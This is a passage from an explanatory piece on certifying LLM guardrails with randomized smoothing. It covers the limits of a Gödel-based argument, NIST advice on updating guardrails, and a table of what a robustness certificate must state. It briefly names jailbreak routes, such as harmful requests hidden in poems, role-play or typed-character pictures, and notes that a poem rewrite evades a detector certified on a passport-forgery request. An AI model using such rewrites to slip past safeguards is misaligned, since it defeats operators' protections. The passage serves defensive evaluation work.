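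This conclusion goes further than the manuscript's argument. The truths that no checker can verify are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a guardrail. The theorem would apply even to a guardrail that blocked every prompt, though no attack would get past it. The many attacks that Vassilev lists, such as requests hidden in poems, role-play or pictures made of typed characters, support the practical warning better than the theorem does.

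Even if the broad conclusion is right and every fixed guardrail has a successful attack somewhere among all possible prompts, a certificate can still be valid, because it covers only the texts near one particular text. For a hundred-word message and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^31 ways to replace up to five words, and the smoothing proof covers them all. A harmful-request detector can have a valid radius of one on "How do I forge a fake passport" and still miss the same request written as a poem, because the poem is far more than one word away.

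Gödel's theorem also allows for methods that sometimes give no answer. It shows that some truths can't be proved within a given set of rules, but it doesn't rule out proving others. Smoothing is already such a method, since it fails to certify many texts that are safe.

NIST advises operators to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when a guardrail fails. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. After each update, an operator has to recompute its published certified accuracy and any calibrated threshold.

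### What the certificate would have to state

The table lists what a manager would need to use a certificate, with invented figures for the gas message. The firm deletes 90% of the words and uses two labels.

| Item | Entry for the gas message |
|---|---|
| Text and label | The message as received on 5 December 2026: "urgent" |
| Changes covered | Up to five words inserted, deleted or replaced, in any combination |
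| Changes not covered | Larger edits in general, and messages with no honest original |
| Type of guarantee | For this message alone, at 99.9% confidence |
| Evidence | 3,860 "urgent" votes from 4,000 shortened copies, after a separate batch chose the label |
| System | Model version, instructions, settings, deletion rate and voting rule |
| Identity of the model | The provider's word, plus the date and result of the firm's last test |
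| Valid until | Any change to the system |
| Correctness | No guarantee; 94% of labels were right on 500 messages that staff had checked |
| Fewest edits that should change the label | Two, according to staff |
| If there is no certificate | The message goes to a person |

If the firm used a test that takes little compute and has a marginal guarantee, the fourth row would have to include the permitted error rate over many messages and the date and source of the calibration set.

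The entries for changes covered and the fewest edits have to appear together because, in this example, they show that a radius of five is too large for the task.
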